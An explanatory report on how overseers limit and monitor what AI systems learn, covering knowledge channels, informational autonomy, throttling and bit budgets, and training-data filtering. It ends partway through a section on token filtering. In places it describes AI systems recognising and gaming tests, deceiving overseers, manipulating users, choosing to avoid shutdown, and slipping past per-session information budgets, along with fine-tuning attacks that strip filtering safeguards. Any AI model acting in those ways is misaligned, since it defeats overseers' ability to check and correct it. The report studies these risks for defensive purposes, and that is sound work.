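# Limiting and monitoring what AI systems learn

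## How AI systems acquire knowledge and where people can intervene

An AI system such as a chatbot or a software agent acquires knowledge from the data its developers train it on, documents it reads while working, notes it keeps between tasks, and further training after release. Limiting and monitoring what AI systems learn means deciding which knowledge may enter by these routes, checking what did enter, and undoing it where possible. The reasons range from keeping weapons-relevant biology out of a public chatbot to stopping an office assistant from basing its advice on a forged document.

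A hospital might use an AI assistant to review medical literature. The assistant's developer trained its language model on a large corpus of web pages and journal articles. When a doctor asks about a drug, the assistant searches the web and reads what it finds. It keeps notes from one job to the next, such as which journals the doctor trusts. Every few months, the developer retrains the model on corrections that users have typed in. If a journal retracts a paper that claimed the drug was safe in pregnancy, the false claim could already have reached the assistant through the training corpus, a web page, one of its own notes, or a user's mistaken correction.

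AI systems acquire knowledge through four channels: training data, context, persistent memory and weight updates. An overseer, the person or organisation entitled to limit, inspect or reverse what a system learns, is responsible for removing a claim the system has picked up. How they do this differs greatly between channels.

### Weights, training and context

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic introduction, describes learning as adjusting these weights. They start out random, and training changes them until inputs lead to useful outputs.

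Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The model practises predicting the next piece of text across the whole corpus, and its weights come to hold facts, style and skills mixed together. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces an output, a person or a program rates it, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely.

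Models are not trained during an ordinary chat. According to Transformer, praising a released model's answer leaves its weights unchanged, and what looks like memory in a commercial chatbot is a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. The text a model can read while producing an answer is called its context, and it can include the question, the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and tool results. Several companies now offer context windows of one to two million tokens (word fragments). Two million tokens is about 25 novels.

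Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole arrangement as two equations, and they are a convenient way to see where each channel enters:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first line, a model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ produces the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ from the new input $x_t$, whatever the read operation $R$ retrieves from the memory store $M_t$, and the current goals $g_t$. In the second line, the write operation $U$ updates the store using the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. Training data and weight updates affect the agent through $\theta$. Context is everything inside the brackets in the first line, and persistent memory is $M$. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they stay fixed while the agent works and change only through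 a weight update.

The two equations also form a loop, since the action at each step goes into the memory and the memory shapes the next action. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs, or reactions to them, become material it learns from. The hospital assistant has a fast loop through its notes and a slow one through user corrections. The slow loop is easy to overlook, but the corrections depend on the assistant's outputs because users can correct only the errors they notice in the answers it gave.

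### How long knowledge lasts and whether anyone can undo it

| Channel | How long the knowledge lasts | Who can inspect it | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | As long as the model stays in use | The developer can search the corpus, but the weights are close to unreadable | Retrain without the data, or try to make the model unlearn it |
| Context | Until the session ends | Anyone with access to the session's log | End the session (actions already taken stand) |
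| Persistent memory | Until somebody deletes the record | The operator, and in some products the user | Delete the record and everything derived from it |
| Weight updates | Until later training overwrites it | The developer can read the new examples, but not the change they caused | Go back to an earlier saved copy, or detach an add-on module |

A fact stored in a model's weights has no identifiable location, so a developer who wants to delete a user's birthday can't look up the record and remove it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks, notes that knowledge in weights has no "tombstone", the marker that a database leaves to record a deletion. Among the methods it reviewed for learning into weights, the survey found none that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and revert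 only that update. Restoring an old copy of the model works, but it also discards everything useful that the model has learned since.

Add-on modules reduce this problem somewhat. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra weights while leaving the base model unchanged, so a bad update stays in the module, which the developer can remove. According to Transformer, the technique suits small updates but cannot handle larger changes in skill. Training the base model itself on new material also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material overwrites old knowledge. To prevent this, the developer has to mix old data back in.

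Ding and colleagues rate context the weakest for governance of all the places they compare, even though it is plain text and temporary. A sentence in the prompt carries no mark of its source unless someone adds one, and old text drops out because the window is full, not because anyone chose to delete it. The rating seems a little harsh if the overseer keeps good logs. In the hospital case, a log would show which page about the drug the assistant read and when, though it could not undo advice the doctor had already followed.

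Persistent memory is stored outside the model's weights. Stored records affect behaviour because the agent retrieves them, as *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) stresses, and $\theta$ stays the same. An operator can therefore find the note about the retracted paper in the store and delete it. However, agents also summarise their notes and index them for search, and Ding and colleagues report that a deletion typically edits the primary store but leaves the summaries and index entries made from it. Only 27 of the 435 works in their collection offered any mechanism for rolling stored information back to an earlier state. Ding and colleagues call the collection a scoped map and not a census, and it covers publications, so the count shows where researchers have put their effort but is weak evidence of how many commercial products can roll back memory.

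Knowledge can also move between channels. If the developer trains the next model on the assistant's notes, the claim about the drug passes into the weights, and deleting the note no longer removes it. According to Du, the only option left is then unlearning (changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge), which is far from ready for production use.

Surveys of AI memory often count three places where knowledge is stored. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), for instance, lists the weights, the context window and external storage. This report counts four because it treats training data and later weight updates separately, although knowledge from both ends up in the weights. Pretraining ends before release, when there is still time to test the result, while updates change a system that people already rely on.

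### What informational autonomy means

Informational autonomy here means the degree to which a system, rather than its overseers, determines what it learns. The term has no settled meaning for AI systems. It differs from the usual sense of agent autonomy, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines as the extent to which an agent operates without user involvement.

The hospital assistant's control over what it learns differs by channel. It has almost none over its corpus, which the developer chose, and a good deal over its context, because it writes its own search queries and picks which results to open. Its control over memory depends on the design. Du describes systems in which fixed rules govern storage, such as summarising every so many turns or expiring records after so many days, so the developer in effect decides. Other systems give the model memory operations as tools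 and let it decide when to use them. A third design uses reinforcement learning to train the model in what to store and discard. Agents trained this way have learned useful behaviours that nobody programmed, such as summarising intermediate results before the context fills up, but it is hard to explain why such an agent kept one record and dropped another.

Developers can have poor control over what a system learns even when the system has low informational autonomy. They choose the training corpus, but no one has read most of it. An assistant that chooses its own web pages has more autonomy, but other people still decide what those pages say, so an attacker can influence the assistant by writing a page that it reads.

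The phrase "informational autonomy" has a worked-out meaning only for people. Gartner (2023), in *Influenceable Autonomy and Predictable Freedom in the IoE*, a doctoral thesis on law and technology, divides human autonomy into intrinsic, relational and informational kinds. A person's informational autonomy suffers when too little information is accessible to them. In one example, an algorithm scores a man as unfit for credit because of his political beliefs, although he never asked for a loan and doesn't know the score exists. Missing information constrains the person in such cases, often unwelcomely, whereas the overseer of an AI system may want the system to lack certain information.

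Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* discusses autonomy in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on the "prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts", meaning what its sensors take in. (Online notes on *Intelligent Agents* give a variant that ends "percepts and learning processes".) Russell and Norvig favor autonomy of this kind. They argue that a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for gaps and mistakes in what its designer gave it. Their example of an agent that fails to do this is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it outside and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and she will do so dozens of times without changing the plan.

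Russell and Norvig recommend that designers give an agent some initial knowledge as well as an ability to learn, because an agent that starts with no knowledge would have to act at random. After enough experience, the agent's behaviour "can become effectively independent of its prior knowledge". Russell and Norvig see this as a benefit, but it is also a problem for an overseer who included safety precautions in that prior knowledge, since the agent's behaviour may stop depending on them.

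The textbook defines autonomy by where a system's knowledge comes from, while informational autonomy depends on who decides what the system learns. A system can easily have the first kind of autonomy and little of the second. Suppose the hospital restricts its assistant to a library that staff picked by hand. The assistant still learns from its own percepts, so it is autonomous in the textbook's sense, but its informational autonomy is low because the staff decided in advance what it could learn.

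### Knowledge, capability and permission

Knowing something, being able to use it, and being allowed to act on it are separate matters for an AI system, and an overseer who confuses them will apply the wrong remedy.

*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines knowledge as facts or relations that a model can stably reproduce and that someone can verify. Capability is the ability to use them. A model can be much better at recalling facts than at using them. Du reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversation histories, fell to 40–60% on MemoryArena, where later parts of a task depend on what the agent learned in earlier parts. MemoryArena also involves web navigation and formal reasoning, so memory probably doesn't explain all of the drop. Still, passing a recall test is weak evidence that an agent will use what it recalls.

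A model whose weights contain nothing about a drug can still answer questions about it well if a search retrieves the right page. Keeping a fact out of one channel, such as the training data, therefore does not stop the system from getting it through another.

Permission means being allowed to act on knowledge. The hospital assistant might have a patient's record number in its notes and software access to the file, but no authorisation to open it. Ding and colleagues give the example of a stored credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. This alone can make a memory system with perfect recall unsafe. The remedy is to revoke the credential, which is usually much easier than making a model forget. But revoking access only helps with actions that pass through other software. It doesn't prevent harm from the answer itself, such as instructions for making a toxin,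 because a model that knows the steps can explain them without a credential.

### What an overseer can do

An overseer has five kinds of intervention available:

- Withhold: keep the knowledge from entering, by dropping retracted papers from the corpus or blocking certain sites during search.
- Separate: let the knowledge in, but confine it to a part of the network or a store that the overseer can switch off or restrict.
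- Remove: delete a record, or change a trained model so that it loses what it learned.
- Gate: hold back a proposed note or weight update until it passes a check.
- Watch: log what the system reads, writes and learns, and raise an alert when something looks wrong.

Gating works best for persistent memory and weight updates, because both have a point just before a change becomes permanent. Monitoring doesn't change anything by itself, but people need it to find notes that should be removed.

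A system that learns freely adapts better to its users and to a changing world, but its overseers can rely less and less on the checks they made before release. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) favors continued learning. It concedes that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively before release, but argues that when conditions change, the system either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, which has its own risks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that was safe at release could become unsafe if malicious users feed it poisoned data or new learning happens to erase its safety training. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe after the update.

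Both sides can be right about the hospital assistant. If its weights never change, it may keep repeating the retracted claim. If it retrains on user corrections, it may drop the claim, but the same update may also make it less cautious about doses. Even with frozen weights, the original tests lose some of their value as the assistant accumulates notes. An assistant with six months of notes does not start each task fresh, but Ding and colleagues observe that most safety reasoning about agents assumes a fresh start.

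## Deciding what a system should not know

Before an overseer can withhold knowledge from an AI system, someone has to decide which knowledge is worth withholding. Researchers have proposed four kinds, each for its own reason:

- Dual-use knowledge has both harmful and beneficial applications. Virology that helps a laboratory design a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and the details of a software flaw help the attacker as well as the engineer who repairs it. The main worry is misuse by people.
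- Private data, such as medical records, can harm the person it describes. No one has to intend this. An assistant might mention one patient's diagnosis while answering a question about another.
- Knowledge of human psychology helps a system explain things clearly, and also to flatter, persuade and deceive.
- Knowledge of the system's own workings and tests covers how developers train the system and how they check its behaviour. A system that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

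### Arguments for keeping a system ignorant

To deceive competent overseers, a system would need to know a good deal, including that it is an AI in training and roughly what its overseers look for. It could not work this out from a small or irrelevant dataset. Much of the evidence it would need is in documents about machine learning and AI safety, which developers could leave out of the training data.

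Removing safety writing from the training data might reduce a model's capability very little. Such writing is a tiny share of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and developers already drop pornographic and copyrighted text for reasons that have little to do with safety. They may therefore be able to gain a lot of safety while losing very little capability. This is a guess, and it is more convincing for safety writing than for machine-learning research as a whole, since good technical text might improve a model's general reasoning. Researchers have measured the effect of filtering biology text, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering in several stages generally hurt general knowledge less than filtering in one.

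Developers also want AI models to help with safety research, which is hard for a model trained without any of it. They could train a model without this material, test it, and only then fine-tune a trusted copy on the safety literature. They would still leave out the most sensitive details, such as exact test procedures. But the test results would apply to the model before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned copy would need new tests.

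In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For one model, they removed documents that a blocklist flagged as discussing AI or portraying intelligent machines badly. They gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a tempting but misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text.

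Tice and colleagues got much better results with another model by adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure, instead of filtering the data. The documents made up about 1% of the training data, and the rate of misaligned choices fell to 9%. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which they had written no synthetic documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, compared with 22% for filtering. Combining both methods gave about the same result as adding the documents alone.

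Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. But the experiment measured which of two actions a model picks, while the argument for ignorance is about whether a system could defeat its overseers' checks if it tried. The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that the relevant text is a tiny share of the corpus. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, presumably because it caught so many passing mentions of AI. A narrower filter would remove less data but miss more of the relevant text.

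The argument about human psychology is older. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), ask researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that works without "human models", meaning models of what people prefer, approve of or do. Their main reason is that human models make it harder to check a system's work.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible. If the system knows about transport but not about how people judge designs, this is good evidence that the designs are sensible, because the system could not have aimed to make them look good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may have produced designs that please reviewers but serve passengers badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by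 studying past papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Leaving out human models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Developers who reject strange designs and adjust the system until its designs look right are still selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it comes from developers choosing between versions of the system, whereas a system with human models can optimise for approval directly.

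They also worry about bugs, such as a programmer accidentally reversing the sign of a system's objective. With that bug, a system built to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them, which is much worse than a puzzle-solver that avoids solving puzzles. Smaller errors matter too, because a system that predicts people accurately is already close to one that manipulates them. An overseer who inspects a network's internals might be able to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether the system is using its knowledge of a person to help or to manipulate them.

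*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, describes "STEM AI", a system that would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use tools for reading the network's internals to check that it was not modeling anything else. Without a detailed picture of people, the system would be much less able to trick them. It could still be very valuable, for instance in protein folding.

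Hubinger sees several problems with the design. A model that considers only technical problems could still build another model that considers other things, so the restriction isn't enough by itself. The system would also be useless for many jobs, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. One of those jobs is AI safety research, since aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. STEM AI might therefore speed up the development of technology, including more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer.

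### Arguments against

Withholding knowledge from a system also prevents its good uses. Vaccine researchers need virology, and security engineers need to know how attacks work. An AI assistant that knows nothing about how patients react to bad news will be bad at helping a doctor deliver it. Specialists could train their own narrow models, which is realistic for a large company but probably not for a small clinic.

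Ignorance can also make safety training less effective. Tice and colleagues trained one model on extra documents about misaligned AI systems, and after safety training it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data. They suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later. The result comes from one small model, but it goes against the assumption that less exposure is always safer.

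A capable system may also recover knowledge that its developers left out, for example by deriving a missing step from general chemistry or by looking it up. In 2023, one could reasonably argue that leaving hacking knowledge out of training would delay a model's ability to hack by several years, because the model would need either strong skill at learning from what it reads or the ability to invent the techniques itself. Agents that search the web have made this argument much weaker, but it still holds for knowledge that is hard both to find and to derive.

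Knowledge of people is especially hard to keep out because the tasks contain it. A transit network is for human passengers, so its specification has to include something about how people travel. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. The choice of problems reveals what people care about, and the required answer format reveals what they find readable. If a system learned nothing about people, its developers would also have to specify every task completely, and explicit specifications usually leave out something that people care about.

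The importance of limiting what an AI system knows about people depends partly on how well people can oversee its reasoning. Feedback on how a system reaches its answers might catch bad reasoning early, but it also teaches the system a lot about the people who give it. Someone optimistic about oversight will accept this, while a pessimist would prefer to train the system on results alone, in a field such as physics where results can be fairly independent of human opinion. Even an optimist has some reason to develop AI for physics and engineering before sales and marketing, because a system needs to know much less about people to do that work.

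### Throttling logical information

Leaving out documents limits what a system observes, but a system can also learn by computing. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, ask whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros). Mathematics determines the answer, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably give each possibility a probability of 0.5. Calculating it would remove this uncertainty without any new observation of the world. Similarly, a system with enough computing power might learn to predict its operators by reasoning at length from the little it has observed of them.

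One proposal is to limit this too. TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sets out the underlying measure. An agent has a knowledge base $K$, a list of computations and their results. Before it runs a new computation $X$, it must ask an overseer, which in this case is a program $P$ that predicts the results of computations nobody has run yet. Let $Y$ be the protected subject, for example how a particular person would respond to any plan the agent might show them. If $X$ gives the result $x$, the information it reveals about $Y$ is

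$$\Delta(x) = S\big[P(Y \mid K)\big] - S\big[P(Y \mid K \cup \{X = x\})\big]$$

where $S$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. The overseer allows the computation only if $\Delta(x) \le \varepsilon$, for some small limit $\varepsilon$. To decide before running $X$, it can take the average of $\Delta$ over the results it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

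The safety argument assumes that $P$ predicts at least as well as the agent. If the agent could use $K$ to predict the person, $P$ could too, and $P$'s uncertainty about $Y$ would be low. The overseer keeps that uncertainty high, so the agent can't predict the person well enough to manipulate them. The agent can still run any computation that reveals little about $Y$, and might find a cure for cancer.

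An example from TsviBT shows how logical information differs from ordinary information. Two difficult, unrelated computations each output 0 or 1, and a third outputs 1 when exactly one of the first two does. In ordinary information theory, learning one of the first two outputs provides no information about the third, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited time can now spend all of it on the other computation. Its confidence in the right answer for the third might rise from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of about 0.28 bits by the formula.

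TsviBT doesn't think throttling works. The most basic problem is that an overseer strict enough to stop the agent from learning about people would also stop it from doing anything useful for them. For example, an agent that finds a cancer treatment doctors will accept has learned something about doctors. The overseer might even block a better method for inverting matrices, since it could help to predict a person as well as a drug's effect.

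If the predictor is powerful enough to compute $Y$ unaided, no result can reduce its uncertainty about $Y$, so it will approve everything. A weaker predictor needs more computing time as $K$ grows, just to read $K$, and with more time, old results that seemed harmless may start to reveal something about $Y$.

Entropy can also be the wrong thing to limit. Suppose the person answers either "yes" or "no", and explains each "no". The agent could become nearly certain of a "yes" to some plan while the predictor becomes less certain how the person would explain a "no". Total entropy might hardly change, even though the agent has learned what it needs to get a bad plan approved.

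Other failures would not show up in the measure at all. A simple learning program with plenty of data on human behaviour could find manipulative messages without modelling a person in detail, so the overseer would have to count observations as well as computations. An approved computation unrelated to $Y$ might be a powerful AI that attacks the overseer. An agent can also do great harm without understanding people at all, for instance by setting off a weapon.

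### An information budget in bits

Many of these failures arise because "how a person would respond to anything" is so broad. Counting information works better when the protected fact is small and well defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* describes one common view that gaining information means reducing the range of possibilities. If $n$ possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 n$ bits.

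Suppose the hospital assistant is analysing an anonymous case study of one of eight patients, each equally likely, and is not supposed to find out which one. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. It asks the records system whether the patient is over sixty, and the answer narrows the possibilities to four patients. The remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the answer revealed 1 bit.

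Suppose the overseer allows any query that reveals at most 1 bit. The assistant asks about age, then ward, then month of admission. If each answer halves the possibilities, these three queries narrow eight patients to one, and each query stays within the limit. A lower limit of $\varepsilon$ bits per query would only make this take longer, since $n$ queries can reveal up to $n\varepsilon$ bits.

The throttling rule has the same weakness, because it compares each new result with the current $K$, which already includes everything revealed earlier. A limit on the total has to compare with the starting point instead:

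$$S\big[P(Y \mid K_0)\big] - S\big[P(Y \mid K_n)\big] \le B$$

Here $K_0$ is what the assistant knew at the start, $K_n$ is what it would know after $n$ queries, and $B$ is the total budget. With $B = 1$ bit, the overseer allows the question about age and refuses the one about the ward. The count also has to continue across sessions. If the assistant saves the answers in its notes and its budget resets every morning, it can ask one question a day and identify the patient on the third.

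Refusals can leak information too. If the assistant asks, "Is it patient 5?", a "no" leaves seven of the eight patients and reveals only about 0.19 bits, while a "yes" reveals all 3. An overseer that looks at the true answer and applies a 1-bit limit will refuse only when the answer is "yes", so the refusal identifies the patient. An overseer that applies the limit to the average over possible answers, about 0.54 bits, will allow the question, and one time in eight the answer will identify the patient. It is safer to refuse any question if even one possible answer would exceed the limit. The refusal then reveals nothing about the true answer because it doesn't depend on it, but the overseer will block many questions that would usually have been harmless.

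A budget in bits also doesn't measure harm. Whether a patient has HIV is a single yes-or-no fact, but the patient could lose their job if it were revealed. The overseer has to decide what needs protecting before setting the budget.

### A procedure for choosing

An overseer can make this decision by working through four questions in order.

1. What is the harm? "Dangerous biology" is too vague to act on. "Someone with little training makes a toxin with the assistant's help" is specific enough to show what that person would need.
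2. What knowledge does the harm require? The aim is to find the part that is both necessary and hard to get elsewhere. If basic chemistry is in every library, withholding it costs a lot and prevents very little.
3. Who needs the same knowledge for good reasons? The overseer should name actual groups of users and ask what they would lose.
4. Through which channels could the knowledge arrive? Each one that stays open weakens the restrictions on the others.

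For the four kinds of knowledge, the answers might look like this:

| Harm | Knowledge it requires | Legitimate users | Likely channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user makes a biological weapon | Rare laboratory methods | Vaccine and biosecurity researchers | Training data, web search |
| The assistant exposes a patient's diagnosis | That patient's record | The patient's own doctors | Retrieved files, notes, training on user conversations |
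| A system manipulates its users | Detailed predictions of how people react | Therapists, teachers, most ordinary users | Almost all human writing, user feedback |
| A system evades its tests | Details of how the tests work | Safety researchers | Training data, web search, notes from earlier tests |

Withholding knowledge from an AI system makes most sense when few people need it and the overseer can block every likely way for the system to learn it, as with unpublished test details. It makes much less sense for human psychology, because almost everyone who uses an assistant benefits from its understanding of people, and the assistant can learn something about them from almost any text.

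Rare laboratory methods are a harder case because some researchers need them. The overseer could keep the knowledge in the system and restrict who can access it, as in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which trains a model to give hazardous answers only when the serving software adds a special marker. The assistant mostly needs a patient's record while a doctor is treating that patient, so the overseer can supply it in context for that task and keep it out of the assistant's notes and the next round of training.

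## Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes selected documents or tokens from the training data so that the model does not learn from them. It is the earliest step an overseer can take to limit what a system knows. A modern corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, so developers need a program to sort them, and most of the difficulty lies in building it.

In experiments for *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues kept weapons-related biology out of language models by removing whole documents from the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) kept out medicine by removing individual tokens.

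### Building a filter

The first step is to define the forget domain (the knowledge to withhold) and the retain domain (the knowledge to keep). O'Brien and colleagues used the material behind WMDP-Bio as their forget domain, rather than real weapons instructions. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vector (a virus used to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy researcher would also need to know.

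The next step is to collect labelled examples. WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 papers from the forget domain and 66,360 on general biology. A filter trained only on scientific papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures and exams. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents.

They built a two-stage filter from these examples. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. A language model picked out scientific terms from the forget papers, and the list was then pruned to 6,178 terms. It includes expected terms such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so it flags many ordinary biology documents.

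The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 documents. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the forget domain. The filter needs little compute (the amount of calculation) because the classifier reviews only the documents that the keyword list flags, which are fewer than 10% of the total. Even the most compute-intensive version, including the compute used to build it, took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model.

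O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion, the "annealing" phase, contained more scientific papers and question-and-answer text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a filtered model could not do worse just because it had less training data.

The last step is to compare the model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. This takes far more compute than running the filter, because it requires a second training run. Each run took about five days on 128 high-end chips. A developer could compare smaller models instead, but the effect of filtering changes with model size, so the results may be misleading.

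The results also depend on the test. On the original WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it was unused to multiple-choice tests. After practice on nearly 100,000 other questions, both models gained about two percentage points, and the filtered one was still about ten points behind.

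### Precision, recall and the threshold

A filter can remove documents it should keep, which deprives the model of useful knowledge, or keep documents it should remove, which lets the model learn unwanted knowledge. Precision measures the first kind of error and is the share of removed documents that belong to the forget domain. Recall measures the second and is the share of forget-domain documents that the filter removes.

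The keyword list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set of expert-labelled documents and 44% once the set included web documents, so more than half of what it flagged in the second test was harmless. Precision also depends on how common unwanted documents are, so these figures don't carry over to a whole corpus. If unwanted documents are rarer in the corpus than in the test set, a larger share of the removals would be mistakes.

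With a classifier, the developer chooses the balance by setting a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for their main experiments they set the threshold at 0.0105 instead of a more obvious value like 0.5. At that setting, the filter removes a document even if the classifier gives it only about a 1% chance of belonging to the forget domain.

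Out of every million annealing documents, the keyword list alone, which O'Brien and colleagues call the strong filter, removes 93,600. The two-stage filter removes 49,600, so the classifier keeps 44,000 documents that the list alone would have removed. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter would remove only 20,200. The lower threshold therefore removes an extra 29,400 documents, all of which the classifier scored as more likely harmless than not.

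The table compares the resulting models. Both filtered models had only the keyword list applied to their web text, and they differ only in the annealing phase. The "separate answers" test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together, and counts the most probable answer as its choice. MMLU is a broad test of school and university subjects.

| Filter in the annealing phase | Documents removed per million | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, separate answers | MMLU |
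| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list alone | 93,600 | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 49,600 | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filters removed most of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing (25%) on the harder test and about half of it on the multiple-choice test. The 44,000 documents that the classifier rescued seem to have been worth keeping. The model trained with the two-stage filter scored almost as well as the unfiltered model on MMLU and slightly worse than the strongly filtered model on multiple-choice questions in the forget domain, where lower scores are better. However, differences of a point or two between models could easily be chance.

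Wherever developers set the filter's threshold, they either accept some dangerous content or lose data that is useful for general capabilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this tradeoff and proposes that developers instead train the unwanted knowledge into a part of the network that they can later delete.

### What the filtered models could still do

Filtering is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't monitor how people use such a model, and users can fine-tune it to undo its safety training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the forget papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after pretraining.

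That is a large improvement, but the methods it is compared with are weak. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that regaining medical knowledge took more than twenty times as much fine-tuning text when pretraining actively suppressed that knowledge in addition to filtering.

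The effects of filtering also lasted through harmless fine-tuning, which may matter more in everyday use because companies routinely fine-tune downloaded models on their own documents. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' scores on weapons-related biology did not rise. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

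Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in their context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in context. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even then, so the two methods complement each other. No combination held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

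How much this matters depends on who controls the context. Anyone can paste a paper into the prompt of an open-weight model, although a person who has already found the right paper may not need much help from the model. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, its ability to use information in its context is useful. The developer could offer everyone the same filtered model but give only trusted researchers access to a database of virology papers.

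O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the forget papers with false facts, then trained models on the results. They hoped these models would be harder to teach the true facts than models trained without the papers. It didn't work. The false papers raised the models' scores on several tests, perhaps because any biology-like text helped them guess. For now, leaving the documents out looks like the better option.

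### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents wastes text. A news story about a war may contain one sentence about an outbreak of disease, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole story. In the corpus that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so filtering by document would have discarded the non-medical half too.

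Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. The models were meant to retain biology, a neighbouring subject. Even for a familiar subject like medicine, they had to decide what to include. They counted virology and neurology as medicine but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. A web page on whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, like the one in the hospital example, would contain both material they counted as medicine and material they did not.

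Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, since nobody has a large stock of hand-marked words. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed weaker signs of being medical, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" has different meanings in a medical paper and a computer manual.

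They then tried two ways of filtering the tokens:

- Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. The model still reads them as context for the words that follow.
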